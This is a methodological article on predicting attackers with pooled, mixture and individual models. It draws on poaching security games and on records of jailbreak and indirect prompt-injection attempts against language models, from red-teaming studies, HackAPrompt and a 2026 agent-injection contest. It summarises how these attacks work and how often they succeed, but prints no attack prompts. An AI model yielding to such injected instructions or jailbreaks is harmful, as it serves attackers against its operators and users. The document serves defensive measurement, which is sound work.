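# Modelling a heterogeneous population of attackers with a single predictive model

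## One model for many attackers

Attacker modelling is predicting what attackers will do, usually from records of what earlier attackers did. An attacker is a person or group trying to obtain something that a defender wants to deny them. Examples include poachers in a national park and people who send jailbreak attempts, which are requests written to make a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse or set up filters to block.

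The easiest way to build a single model of many attackers is to pool their records and fit one set of parameters, as if one typical attacker had produced all the data. Real attackers differ a great deal, from those who try once out of curiosity to those who work at an attack for weeks. How much these differences matter depends largely on what the defender wants to predict.

### What the predictions are for

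In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the agent, such as its next action, its goal or its class of behaviour. A defender can therefore choose whether to predict an attacker's next action or something more general.

The coarsest prediction is a forecast of totals: how many attacks will come, where, and how many will succeed. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues divided Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda into 2,522 cells of one square kilometre and used 13 years of ranger records to predict which cells poachers would attack. In a month-long field test, rangers who followed the forecasts found about ten times as many signs of illegal activity as the historical average. A one-month comparison with past averages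 is weak evidence for the exact figure, but the forecast clearly had some use, and it needed no information about who the poachers were.

An average over everyone who ever sent a bad request is a poor guide to one attacker's next action. For example, if a service has refused the same account four times, its operators may want to know whether a fifth request is coming and how likely it is to work.

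Choosing a defence is the most demanding use of a model, because attackers react to the choice. Researchers usually treat the problem as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a randomised plan and the attacker observes it before picking a target. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists several deployed systems of this kind, including dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour. In the wildlife version, PAWS (the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a learned model takes a proposed level of patrol effort and returns the probability that rangers will find a snare. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes how an optimiser then searches for the patrols with the highest expected number of finds, given that every patrol must start and end at its post. The model therefore has to make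 accurate predictions for patrol plans that nobody has tried.

### Where the question arose

The early security games had almost no attack data to learn from. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes poaching, by contrast, as having many adversaries, frequent attacks, little planning before each attack, and enough recorded attacks to fit a model of how the attackers decide.

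The records came without names, however. Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, explain that rangers who find a wire snare mostly do not find the person who set it. The snare yields a place and a date. Now and then rangers catch a poacher who confesses where he put his snares, and that links several attacks to one person, but such cases are rare. Fitting one model to the whole population was the obvious response. Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, call it the prevalent approach in wildlife protection and give the same reason: rangers mostly cannot tell one poacher's traces from another's. (Their own concern is that a deceptive attacker can exploit such a model.)

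Yang and colleagues recognise that poachers differ, describing well-funded criminal groups working alongside people with snares and poison. They tried to recover some of this variety by using records of both anonymous crimes and captured poachers. In their simulations, with 50 anonymous crimes and three captured poachers in each round, learning from both kinds of record led to better patrols than learning from either alone. The simulated poachers followed the researchers' own behavioural model, so the result supports the method only where that model is roughly right.

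Pooling data across parks can also fail. Poaching patterns, ranger resources and terrain vary so much between parks that, according to *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025), researchers cannot simply combine their data and train one universal model.

### How attackers differ

Skill here means an attacker's per-attempt success rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Game theorists often use the word differently. Rampal and Stragliotto (2023), in *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium*, measure a player's skill by how closely their choices follow the payoffs. An attacker can be good at spotting the weakest target but bad at breaking into it, so the two kinds of skill need separate numbers.

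Persistence, the number of attempts an attacker makes, is easy to mistake for skill in published success rates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Repeatedly sending identical requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50% when a language model, Qwen3, judged the answers. Persistence alone may therefore help an unskilled attacker succeed, although the paper does not establish how many of the extra successes are real and how many are incoherent answers wrongly counted as successes.

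More skilled attackers may also be more persistent. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives each attacker a private type and an attack intensity and allows any correlation between them. The defender's model then needs a count for every combination of type and intensity, because separate totals would not show, for example, that the most capable attackers also attack most often.

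Attackers also differ in their aims. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives a minimal example with two types of poacher who differ only in how much a successful attack is worth to them, which depends on black-market prices at the time. Similarly, two people attempting jailbreaks may be equally skilled and persistent, but one wants a rude joke and the other wants instructions for a weapon, a difference that can't be seen in a count of successes.

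Attackers also differ in what they do after being blocked. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, found in real poaching data that more patrols in one region reduced poaching there in the next period, and that the poachers moved to neighbouring regions. A person whose request a language model refuses may give up, reword it or open a second account. Persistence is hard to measure because it depends partly on the defence. An attacker who stops at the first success will make fewer attempts against a weak defence than against a strong one.

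### An invented population

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 attackers try to get past a defence over some period.

| Group | Attackers | Attempts each | Per-attempt success rate | Total attempts | Expected successes | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 2 | 0.1% | 1,800 | 1.8 | 2% |
| Persistent | 90 | 20 | 1% | 1,800 | 18 | 15% |
| Expert | 10 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 83% |
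| All | 1,000 | | 2.6% (pooled) | 4,600 | about 120 | 100% |

The experts are 1% of the people and account for about 83% of the successes. Multiplying the pooled rate of 2.6% by the 4,600 attempts gives the right total, but no attacker has that rate. It is 26 times the casual attackers' rate and about a quarter of the experts'. It also weights each attacker by their number of attempts. Counting each person once, the average per-attempt rate is only 0.28%.

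The forecast total stays accurate only while the mix of attackers stays the same. If the ten experts stop attacking, 3,600 attempts remain, and the pooled rate gives a forecast of 94 successes when only about 20 will occur.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar criticism about variants of a jailbreak rather than the people using it. The paper proposes a measure of the variation that a single published rate leaves out, calculated by subtracting the mean success rate from the best variant's rate and dividing the result by the best variant's rate. It is 0 when all variants do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of them works. For the three groups above, whose rates average 3.7%, it is 0.63.

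### Pooled, mixture and individual models

A pooled model has one set of parameters, fitted to all attackers together. For the invented population, that is a single figure, 2.6%. Anyone using the model assumes either that the attackers are alike or that their differences will keep averaging out as they did in the records. Economists call the imaginary person behind such a model a representative agent. Bland, in *Representative agent and participant-specific models*, warns of heterogeneity bias, the error caused by treating a parameter as the same for everyone when it varies, and mostly avoids pooled models in his own work. He still recommends building one first, because it exposes coding and computing problems while the model is simple.

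A mixture model supposes that each attacker belongs to one of several types, with a stated share for each. A type is a complete description of how one kind of attacker behaves: it gives a probability for each action after any history. If type k has share π_k, the probability of one attacker's whole record is

Σ_k π_k × Π_t P(a_t | h_t, k),

where a_t is the attacker's action at step t and h_t is everything that happened before it. The multiplication over steps sits inside the sum over types because an attacker who starts as an expert remains one throughout. The model thus assumes that types do not change, and that the list of types covers the people who actually turn up. The list need not be short, or even finite. Yang and colleagues let the parameters follow a normal distribution, which amounts to infinitely many types, and Bland, in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium with discrete types*,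 notes that the line between discrete and continuous types blurs once there are many of them.

An individual model has parameters fitted or adjusted to one attacker's own record. It doesn't assume that other people are a guide, but it requires the defender to know which records belong to that attacker, to have enough of them, and to trust that the attacker's behaviour is stable. Bland fits a model to one participant in an experiment who chose 78 times between two ways of dividing money with somebody else. One parameter measured how much the participant minded earning less than the other person, and its 95% interval ran from −0.26 to 0.51. Even with 78 choices, the interval excluded only extreme values and included zero, so it was still unclear whether the participant minded at all. In the invented population, 900 of the 1,000 attackers leave far fewer records, at two attempts each.

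The defender can use Bayes' rule to estimate an individual attacker's type from the mix of types in the population and what the attacker does. The defender starts with a probability for each type, called the prior, multiplies it by the probability that an attacker of that type would do what this one just did, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. For example, a new attacker from the invented population has a 1% prior probability of being an expert. If the first attempt succeeds, the posterior probability is 0.01 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1), or about 36%.

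### One number for a whole population

Success rates describe what happens once an attacker has chosen a target. For the choice itself, security researchers have relied heavily on the quantal response model, in which better options attract more attacks without attracting all of them. The probability that an attacker picks target i is

q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j),

where U_i is what the attacker expects to gain from target i. Nguyen and colleagues calculate it as U_i = x_iP_i + (1 − x_i)R_i, where x_i is the probability that the defender is guarding the target, R_i the attacker's reward if it is unguarded and P_i the penalty if it is guarded. The parameter λ sets how closely choices follow these gains. At λ = 0 the attacker ignores them and picks every target with equal probability. With a very large λ the attacker practically always picks the best one.

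An example with two targets shows what happens when a single λ is used to model many attackers. Suppose target A is worth one unit more than target B, so that the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−λ)). Half the attackers choose at random (λ = 0) and half choose carefully (λ = 4). The random half pick A 50% of the time and the careful half 98%, for an overall rate of 74%. A single λ of about 1.05 gives the same 74%, so the pooled model fits these data perfectly, even though no attacker has a λ near 1.05 and the average λ is 2.

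Now the defender acts on the pooled model and moves guards from A to B, which widens the gap in value to three units. The careful attackers almost always pick A, the random ones still pick it half the time, and A's overall share is 75%. The pooled model showed no error before the move, but it now predicts 96% for A and only 4% for B, where 25% of the attacks occur, because it greatly overstates how much the extra guards deter attackers.

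Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that, with two options, a single λ fitted to a mixed population is always below the true average, so the population looks less rational than it is. The shortfall disappears as the gap between the options shrinks to zero. As the gap becomes very large, the fitted λ approaches a value between the smallest λ in the population and the geometric mean. In the example, refitting after the guards have moved lowers λ from 1.05 to 0.37, although no attacker has changed.

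The natural fix is to let the parameters vary between people. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer) does this for λ. In security games, *When AI helps Wildlife Conservation* (Kar, 2017) describes the same step for a variant that replaces U_i with a weighted sum of guard coverage, reward and penalty. The original version uses one set of weights for all attackers, which its successor replaces with a distribution of weights. Yang and colleagues found support for this change in laboratory games.

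These models can also fail for reasons other than variety among attackers, and in the field those reasons may matter more. Kar and colleagues compared two kinds of model that both pooled all the poachers in the Ugandan records. They found that decision trees, which sort cells by a series of simple tests, predicted attacks better than CAPTURE, a more complex model related to quantal response that sometimes rated 80% of the cells as almost certain targets.

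## Collecting records of attackers and their attempts

The operator of a language model usually knows more about who is attacking than a park ranger knows about poachers, because each request arrives at a known time, in a known conversation and often from a known account. But many of the datasets that researchers share omit these details, and without them nobody can tell whether the attackers in a dataset differ from each other.

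### Choosing what counts as one record

A defender can keep records of single requests, conversations, accounts or attackers. Suppose the defender facing the invented population of 1,000 attackers records only requests and their outcomes. The file then has 4,600 rows, about 120 of them successes. A population of identical attackers who all succeed on 2.6% of attempts would leave a file that looks the same. Collecting more rows doesn't help, because each row holds one success or failure and the mix of attackers affects only the average success rate. To tell the two populations apart, the defender needs to know which attempts came from the same attacker.

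Grouping requests into conversations shows what people do after a refusal, such as rewording the request, but not what they do if they open a new conversation. An attacker who tries once in each of 20 conversations therefore looks like 20 people who each tried once. The success rate also depends on whether attempts are counted by request or by conversation. If an attacker gets through on the fourth request of a conversation, the rate is 25% per request and 100% per conversation.

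Accounts let the defender link conversations held on different days, but an attacker may use several accounts, and several people may share one. Suppose each of the ten experts spreads 100 attempts over 20 accounts. The defender then sees 1,190 accounts, and the 200 that belong to experts have only five attempts each, with an average of half a success. The experts' 83% of successes comes from 17% of the accounts instead of 1% of the attackers, and the most dangerous attackers look less persistent than the middle group.

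Mixture models and individual models describe attackers, but a service never observes attackers directly. Defenders have to estimate which accounts belong to the same attacker, which introduces errors. The safest course is to store every request, including failed ones, with its conversation, account, time and the version of the model that answered it. Defenders can then group requests into larger units later without losing the individual records, as they would if they stored only summaries.

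### User identifiers in public chat logs

Few public collections of conversations allow this kind of grouping. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compiles a million conversations with ChatGPT, along with timestamps, the user's state and country, request headers and hashed IP addresses. Hashing replaces each address with a fixed code, so researchers can see that two conversations came from the same address without learning the address. A hashed address nearly identifies a user, although a household may share one address and one person may use several.

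The million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) come from a website where anyone could chat with language models without registering, so there were no accounts to record. The researchers deliberately kept unsafe conversations in the release, which makes it useful for finding jailbreak attempts. In datasets of this kind, each conversation comes with details such as the model, the language and the results of an automated moderation check (*JailbreakHunter*, 2024), but none of these three shows which conversations came from the same person.

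*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) merges several public datasets, including both of these, into 2.2 million conversations. The common format has a conversation identifier and, where available, a timestamp, but the paper lists no user identifier. When the researchers read a sample from three of their sources, most of the conversations were general questions or tests of what the system could do. They thought these were probably preparation for a later jailbreak attempt, but checking whether the later attempts took place would require knowing which conversations belong to the same user.

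Sampling can lose much of an attacker's history even where identifiers exist. *ToxicChat* (2023) used a random sample of interactions from two weeks of traffic on a public chatbot demonstration, aiming for about 10,000 to label by hand. Random sampling suited its aim of reproducing the true share of toxic conversations, but it works badly for modelling attackers. A random 10% of the attempts in the invented population would include, on average, only two from each persistent attacker and would miss 81% of the casual attackers. Experts would make up nearly 4% of the attackers in the sample, instead of 1%. A defender who can't keep everything should sample attackers, or at least accounts, and keep all of their attempts.

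### How concentrated the attacks are

The best records of repeated attempts by known individuals come from red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large example, in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks for the AI company Anthropic. Each attack was a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns. About 50 of the workers, or 15%, made about 80% of the attacks.

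The language models in that study are long out of date, but the records are still a good example of what to keep. The researchers assigned workers to models at random, and the released file gives each worker an anonymous number, so anyone can work out how each person did. The researchers also estimated how effective each worker was, using a random-intercept model, which is a regression that gives every person their own baseline. The score of attack j by worker i is

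s_ij = μ + b_i + β·x_ij + ε_ij,

where μ is the overall average, b_i is the worker's own baseline relative to that average, x_ij covers the size and safety training of the language model, the harmfulness of the worker's stated plan and the platform that recruited the worker, and ε_ij is whatever remains. Some workers turned out to be particularly effective and others were not.

Recent competitions have produced even more uneven records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read while working, such as an email. The contest drew 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 participants made about 88% of the attempts,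 or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studies a capture-the-flag event, a contest in which players break into practice systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text. Two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran it for ten days in September 2025, and the paper mentions no prizes. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges, and 72 solved all of them. Among the 217, 124 solved ten or more and the other 93 solved about five each on average, which suggests a milder split than the one the paper describes between an elite and a long tail of players who solved very little. The 287 registrants who solved nothing may have tried and failed or may never have started.

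Because there were only 11 challenges, the scores also hide any differences in skill among the 72 players who solved them all. Some of them could perhaps have solved far harder challenges than others.

### Activity and skill

In the 2026 contest, the top 50 competitors made about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successful ones, which is what would happen if everyone had the same success rate, 3.2%, and some people tried far more often. These figures therefore don't establish that the busiest competitors were also the most skilled, although Dziemian and colleagues write that a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results. Skill could still have differed, since both percentages are approximate and the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most successes.

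An attacker's success rate also depends on the target. In the same contest, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against the most vulnerable model and 0.5% against the most resistant. The organisers hid the models' names, but competitors could switch between models freely, so two equally skilled people could have a 17-fold difference in success rate. The random assignment that Ganguli and colleagues used greatly reduces this problem. It doesn't show whether skilled people make more attempts or become skilled by making them, because people who make thousands of attempts get a lot of practice, and people who succeed early have a reason to carry on.

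Many successes can also come from a single good idea. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. The largest contained 63 successful attacks, all from one person, and three of the other four groups also came from one person each. Counting the attacks in such a group as independent successes would exaggerate how much evidence the file contains about that person's chances on a new kind of target.

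The final challenge of the capture-the-flag event provides better evidence of unequal skill. All 124 players who solved at least ten challenges attempted it, and 73 succeeded. Of the other 93 players, 46 attempted it and one succeeded. The final challenge counts towards the ten, which could make the comparison circular, but only one of the 73 needed it to reach ten. Persistence may explain part of the gap, because Bozdemir and colleagues measured effort by how often players launched a challenge, not how many messages they sent during it. With each person's attempts and successes, a defender can test statistically whether differences in success are larger than chance would produce.

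### Which attempts go into a success rate

The 2023 HackAPrompt competition shows how much a success rate depends on which attempts are recorded. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, report that it had more than 2,800 participants and $37,500 in prizes. Competitors could test prompts in a practice area before submitting final ones for scoring. Only 7.7% of the 560,161 practice prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 submitted prompts.

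Both files cover the same competition, challenges and three language models. The gap probably exists because people mostly submitted prompts that they had already seen work. The 83.2% therefore measures something like the chance that a working prompt works again when the organisers rerun it. Someone predicting whether an attacker's next attempt will succeed needs a figure closer to 7.7%.

Even that figure calls for caution, because the scoring rules rewarded short prompts. Competitors had a reason to keep experimenting after beating a challenge, so some of the recorded failures may be attempts to shorten a prompt that already worked. The number of submissions is also uncertain. The paper's datasheet lists 58,257 prompts in 7,332 submission files, but the success table lists 41,596 prompts. The analysis mostly leaves out a tenth challenge that nobody solved, but this would account for at most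 one prompt per file, less than half of the difference.

The practice file, which has most of the failures, also doesn't track users. The submission file partly identifies users by grouping up to ten prompts that one user sent in together, but it has few failures. Neither file is enough to estimate how success rates vary between attackers.

The 2026 contest has a similar gap between its two possible success rates. Competitors saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts they submitted succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The organisers also removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario, which keeps one person's repeats from dominating the results but makes people who resend the same text look less persistent than they are.

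The records also need a definition of success. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to rate their own attacks from 0 to 4, then had three reviewers rate 1,000 of them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the attacker and the reviewers was 0.32 for the full ratings and 0.49 for a simple yes or no. Self-ratings alone can't distinguish skilled attackers from those who rate themselves generously. The researchers' plot of individual effectiveness instead uses an automatic harmlessness score, which applies the same standard to everyone but makes its own errors.

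Automatic labels can also affect which attacks enter the dataset. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's and the model's words as toxic. If a user politely asked for dangerous instructions and the model politely provided them, the conversation would probably count as normal.

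### People missing from the records

Red-teaming records come from volunteers, whose incentives differ from those of people who misuse a deployed model. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some of them used a template to produce many near-identical attacks. Part of the concentration of attacks in that study may therefore be due to the pay scheme. A person with a real harmful aim isn't paid per attempt and risks losing their account, so they may make fewer attempts and choose them more carefully.

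Volunteers may also leave out whole areas of misuse. The 2022 records contain no attacks that asked the models to write harmful code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff also found kinds of attack that worked but don't appear in the crowdworkers' data. In the 2026 contest, attackers could see the agent's whole conversation before they acted, which real attackers usually can't, and the organisers asked some providers to switch off additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attempt, not as estimates of how often attacks happen in the real world.

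Conversations from ordinary users avoid the problem of payment but have their own biases. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) built a set of 609 prompts from chats with a social chatbot that users had posted on a Korean forum. People probably post the chats they find funny or impressive, and someone planning a crime has good reason not to post at all. Public chat sites record chats whether or not users choose to share them, but *JailbreakHunter* suggests that jailbreak attempts are typically more common there than on commercial services like ChatGPT, because users can stay anonymous. A rate measured on one kind of site may therefore not apply to the other.

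Threat reports from model providers come closer to real misuse. They describe cases that a provider detected, investigated and decided to publish, so they can show that a kind of attacker exists but not how common it is. Suppose a provider facing the invented population investigates only people who make at least ten attempts, and finds 100 attackers, ten of whom are experts. An analyst who assumed the whole population had this mix would give a new attacker a 10% prior probability of being an expert, which is ten times too high. After one successful attempt, the posterior would be 53% instead of the correct 36%. The provider could find the mistake by also investigating a random sample of the accounts below its threshold.

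## Testing whether one model is enough

A defender who knows which attacker made each attempt can check whether a pooled model describes the attackers well enough. The simplest check needs only each attacker's number of attempts and successes. Later checks need a fitted model to compare with the pooled one, and eventually a decision that depends on the predictions.

### Comparing success counts

Even if every attacker had the same per-attempt success rate, some would succeed more often than others by luck. The defender needs to know whether the counts differ by more than luck would produce. Suppose attacker i makes n_i attempts and succeeds s_i times, and p is the pooled success rate. The usual statistic is

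X² = Σ_i (s_i − n_i p)² / (n_i p(1 − p)).

The numerator of each fraction is the squared gap between the attacker's successes and the number that the pooled rate predicts. The denominator is the average squared gap if the gap is due only to chance. If all attackers have the same success rate, each therefore adds about 1, and X² is close to the number of attackers minus one (we subtract one because p comes from the same data). A much larger total is evidence that the rates differ.

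For example, suppose five attackers make 20 attempts each and succeed 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 times. The pooled rate is 10%, which predicts two successes each, and each denominator is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. The squared differences sum to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 36 = 46, so X² is 46/1.8, or about 25.6, compared with about 4 expected if the rates were equal. Standard tables put the probability of a value at least this large at about 1 in 26,000. The tables are unreliable when attackers have so few expected successes, so it is safer to assign the ten successes at random to the 100 attempts many times and count how often X² is at least as large. The exact probability is about 1 in 8,400, which is still strong evidence against equal rates.

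The statistic can also miss large differences. In the invented population of 1,000 attackers, equal rates would give an X² of about 999, but the true rates give only about 385. The 900 casual attackers succeed so rarely that each adds about 0.09 instead of 1, and the ten experts, who add about 25 each, don't offset this. A defender looking for an unusually large value would wrongly conclude that the attackers are alike. Limiting the test to the 100 attackers with at least ten attempts solves the problem, because X² is then about 173, compared with about 99 if their rates were equal.

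Factors other than differences in skill can make X² large. Some attackers may have chosen easier targets, in which case the defender should replace n_i p with the sum of the pooled success rates for the targets that attacker i tried, and adjust the denominator in the same way. Others may have sent many copies of one working prompt, and the defender should count those copies as a single success. If attackers stop at their first success, no attacker can have more than one, so the defender should instead compare how many attempts each attacker needed.

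### Calibration within groups

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. The pooled model of the invented population is calibrated overall, since it gives every attempt a 2.6% chance and 2.6% of attempts succeed. The check is whether it remains calibrated within groups of attempts. Here are the results when the groups depend on how many attempts the attacker has already made:

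| Attempt number | Attempts | Successes predicted by the pooled model | Successes expected from the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2,000 | 52 | 6 |
| 3–20 | 1,800 | 47 | 34 |
| 21–100 | 800 | 21 | 80 |

The pooled model predicts about nine times the true number of successes for first and second attempts, and about a quarter of the true number after the twentieth attempt. The defender must group attempts using information available before each attempt, such as the attempt number, target or account age. If the groups depend on how many successes each attacker had in total, the model will look miscalibrated even when all the attackers are identical.

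A table like this shows that the pooled model is wrong but not why. Identical attackers who improve with practice would also succeed more often on later attempts. To distinguish practice from a mix of types, the defender can follow the same attackers over time. An expert's success rate in the invented population stays at 10%, whereas a learner's would rise. In either case, adding the attempt number to the pooled model would fix the errors in this table without dividing attackers into types.

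### Testing on new attackers

A defender can compare a pooled model with a mixture model by fitting both to some of the attackers and scoring their predictions for the rest. A suitable score is the probability that each model gives to a new attacker's whole record. If a new attacker makes 100 attempts and succeeds ten times, a mixture model with the true shares and success rates of the invented population gives this record nearly six times the probability that the pooled model does, even though it starts with only a 1% chance that the attacker is an expert. If an attacker fails twice and stops, the mixture model gives that record a probability of 99.5% and the pooled model gives it 94.9%. The gain is small but applies to almost all of the 900 casual attackers.

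Splitting the data randomly by request, with 70% for fitting and 30% for testing, can put the same attacker's requests in both sets. An expert with 100 attempts would have about 70 in the fitting set and 30 in the test set. A model with a separate parameter for each account can learn the expert's success rate from the 70 and predict the 30 well, but it has no parameter for a new attacker. Repeated wording causes the same problem. In the 2026 prompt injection contest, one person produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks. A random split would put about 44 of these in the fitting set and 19 in the test set, and a model that had memorised the wording would get the 19 right without having learned anything about other attackers. Splitting by account also leaks information in this way when one attacker uses many accounts.

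If the defender wants to predict the next attempts of people it already knows, it should split each person's record by time, fit the model to the earlier attempts and test it on the later ones.

The number of attackers in the test set also matters more than the number of requests. If a defender holds out 30% of the invented population, the test set will contain three experts on average, and about 3% of the time it will contain none. Repeating the split with different people shows how much the result depends on a few of them.

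Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, show why testing on new people is useful. They analysed three experiments in which players chose one of eight guarded gates to attack. They fitted nine models of how the players chose, first to everyone together and then to each player separately, and scored them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In the first experiment, the model that scored best for everyone together was the best for only 8 of the 102 players individually. In the other two, the model that scored best for everyone together was also the best for more individual players than any other model, but for only 282 of 653 players and 96 of 294.

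Cui and John conclude that attackers decide in different ways. This is plausible, but some of the variety they found would appear even if all the players were identical. With nine similar models and only 25 to 40 choices per player, luck would decide which model fits best for many players. Because each player made few choices, the score they used for individuals also penalises extra parameters more heavily than the pooled score did, and so favours simpler models. They scored the models on the same choices they used to fit them. Simulating 102 identical players from the best pooled model and repeating the comparison would show how much variety luck alone produces.

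### Whether the better model changes a decision

A mixture model may predict better without changing what a provider does. If a provider plans to review every successful jailbreak in the invented population, it needs enough staff for about 120 reviews under either model. But if it can closely watch only ten accounts, it needs to know which accounts are likely to belong to experts, and the pooled model can't help with that because it gives every account the same success rate.

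Better predictions don't always lead to better defences. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) tested how closely a model's accuracy correlated with the performance of the defence built on it. The correlation was strong in data from an earlier security game in which attackers picked one target. It was extremely weak in network games, in which attackers chose a route to a target while the defender guarded some of the links, even with enough data for the models' accuracy to level off. Among training sets of equal size, the correlation was stronger when attackers in the data had a wider range of choices.

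In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe explain how an accurate model can produce a poor defence. In their extreme example, all the recorded attacks happened under a single patrol plan. A model can predict attacks under that plan very accurately and still be badly wrong about every other plan, including the best one. They prove that a defence based on a learned model will be close to the best possible if, among other conditions, the data include many plans similar to the best plan and many similar to the one the model recommends. They therefore advise defenders to collect data on attacks under varied plans instead of on many attacks under a few.

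This problem affects both pooled and mixture models. It hid differences between attackers in the two-target example near the start, where a single λ fitted perfectly until the guards moved. A language model's operator could check for it by fitting both kinds of model to attempts from before a filter change and testing them on new attackers from after the change.

### The metro experiment

In *Adversaries Wising Up*, Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what a pooled model can hide and how hard it is to improve on one. They recruited 215 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 24 who failed a comprehension test about the game, leaving 191. Each person played a criminal in a simulated metro with six stations. Visiting a station earned a reward unless one of two patrolling officers was there, and travelling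 to a distant station took more of the player's limited time. Players knew how often officers visited each station on average, but not where the officers were at that moment. Each player received $1 plus one cent per point.

*Know Your Adversary*, an earlier study that used the same game, had found distinct groups of players. However, a random rule for ending the game partly determined how many choices each person made, which might have created some of the differences. Abbasi and colleagues therefore gave everyone at least 50 choices. They also gave each player a mobility score, the share of choices in which the player moved to a different station. They then used clustering, which groups similar records, and found three groups. Low-mobility players moved in at most 10% of their choices, high-mobility players moved in at least 70%, and medium-mobility players fell in between.

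Players with lower mobility chose better stations. When stations are ranked by expected reward per unit of time, with 1 the highest, low-mobility players attacked stations with an average rank of 1.2, medium-mobility players 1.7 and high-mobility players 3.0. Across individuals, mobility had a correlation of −0.9 with the expected reward of the stations attacked, but only −0.36 with the final score.

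Chance is unlikely to explain the groups. If every player had moved in about half of their choices, and each choice had been independent of the last, almost all of the mobility scores would have fallen between 30% and 70%. Some of the difference between players might come from the metro maps, since the researchers assigned each player to one of four layouts.

Abbasi and colleagues then fitted the quantal response model, first to all the players and then to each group. They estimated λ on a random 70% of participants and tested the model on the other 30%. The next table lists the fitted values of λ and the error, which is the root mean square difference between the predicted and actual shares of attacks. The last column gives the error for a version that the researchers updated after every ten choices.

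| Players | λ | Error | Error with updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Low mobility | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Medium mobility | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| High mobility | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The pooled λ of 0.41 doesn't describe any of the groups. For two stations whose expected rewards differ by one unit, it predicts that players will choose the better one 60% of the time. The groups' own values predict 78% for low-mobility players, 67% for medium and 52% for high, the last of which is close to the 50% expected from random choice. The size of these gaps partly reflects how the researchers formed the groups. They calculated mobility and λ from the same choices, so a player who finds the best station and stays there will have both low mobility and a high λ.

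Separate models for each group had errors of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.25, no lower than the pooled model's 0.25. This doesn't show that the groups were useless, because errors measured on different groups aren't directly comparable. For example, a model that predicts equal numbers of attacks on each of the six stations has an error of 0 for a group that attacks at random, but 0.37 for a group that always attacks the same station. Low-mobility players concentrated on the best stations, which leaves room for larger errors, so even a model that suits them may have a larger error than a poor model of people who choose nearly at random. Smaller groups also have noisier shares of attacks, which adds to the error.

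A fair comparison would apply the pooled λ of 0.41 to the held-out players in each group and compare its error with that of the group's own λ. Abbasi and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results don't show whether separate models helped. Even if separate models predicted clearly better, they would be hard to use in practice, because the researchers needed a player's choices to identify the player's group, and a defender facing a new attacker doesn't have those choices yet.

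Updating the model over time lowered the error more clearly. The error fell from 0.33 to 0.20 for low-mobility players and from 0.27 to 0.17 for medium-mobility players, although Abbasi and colleagues describe the medium group's improvement as not significant. It rose slightly for high-mobility players.

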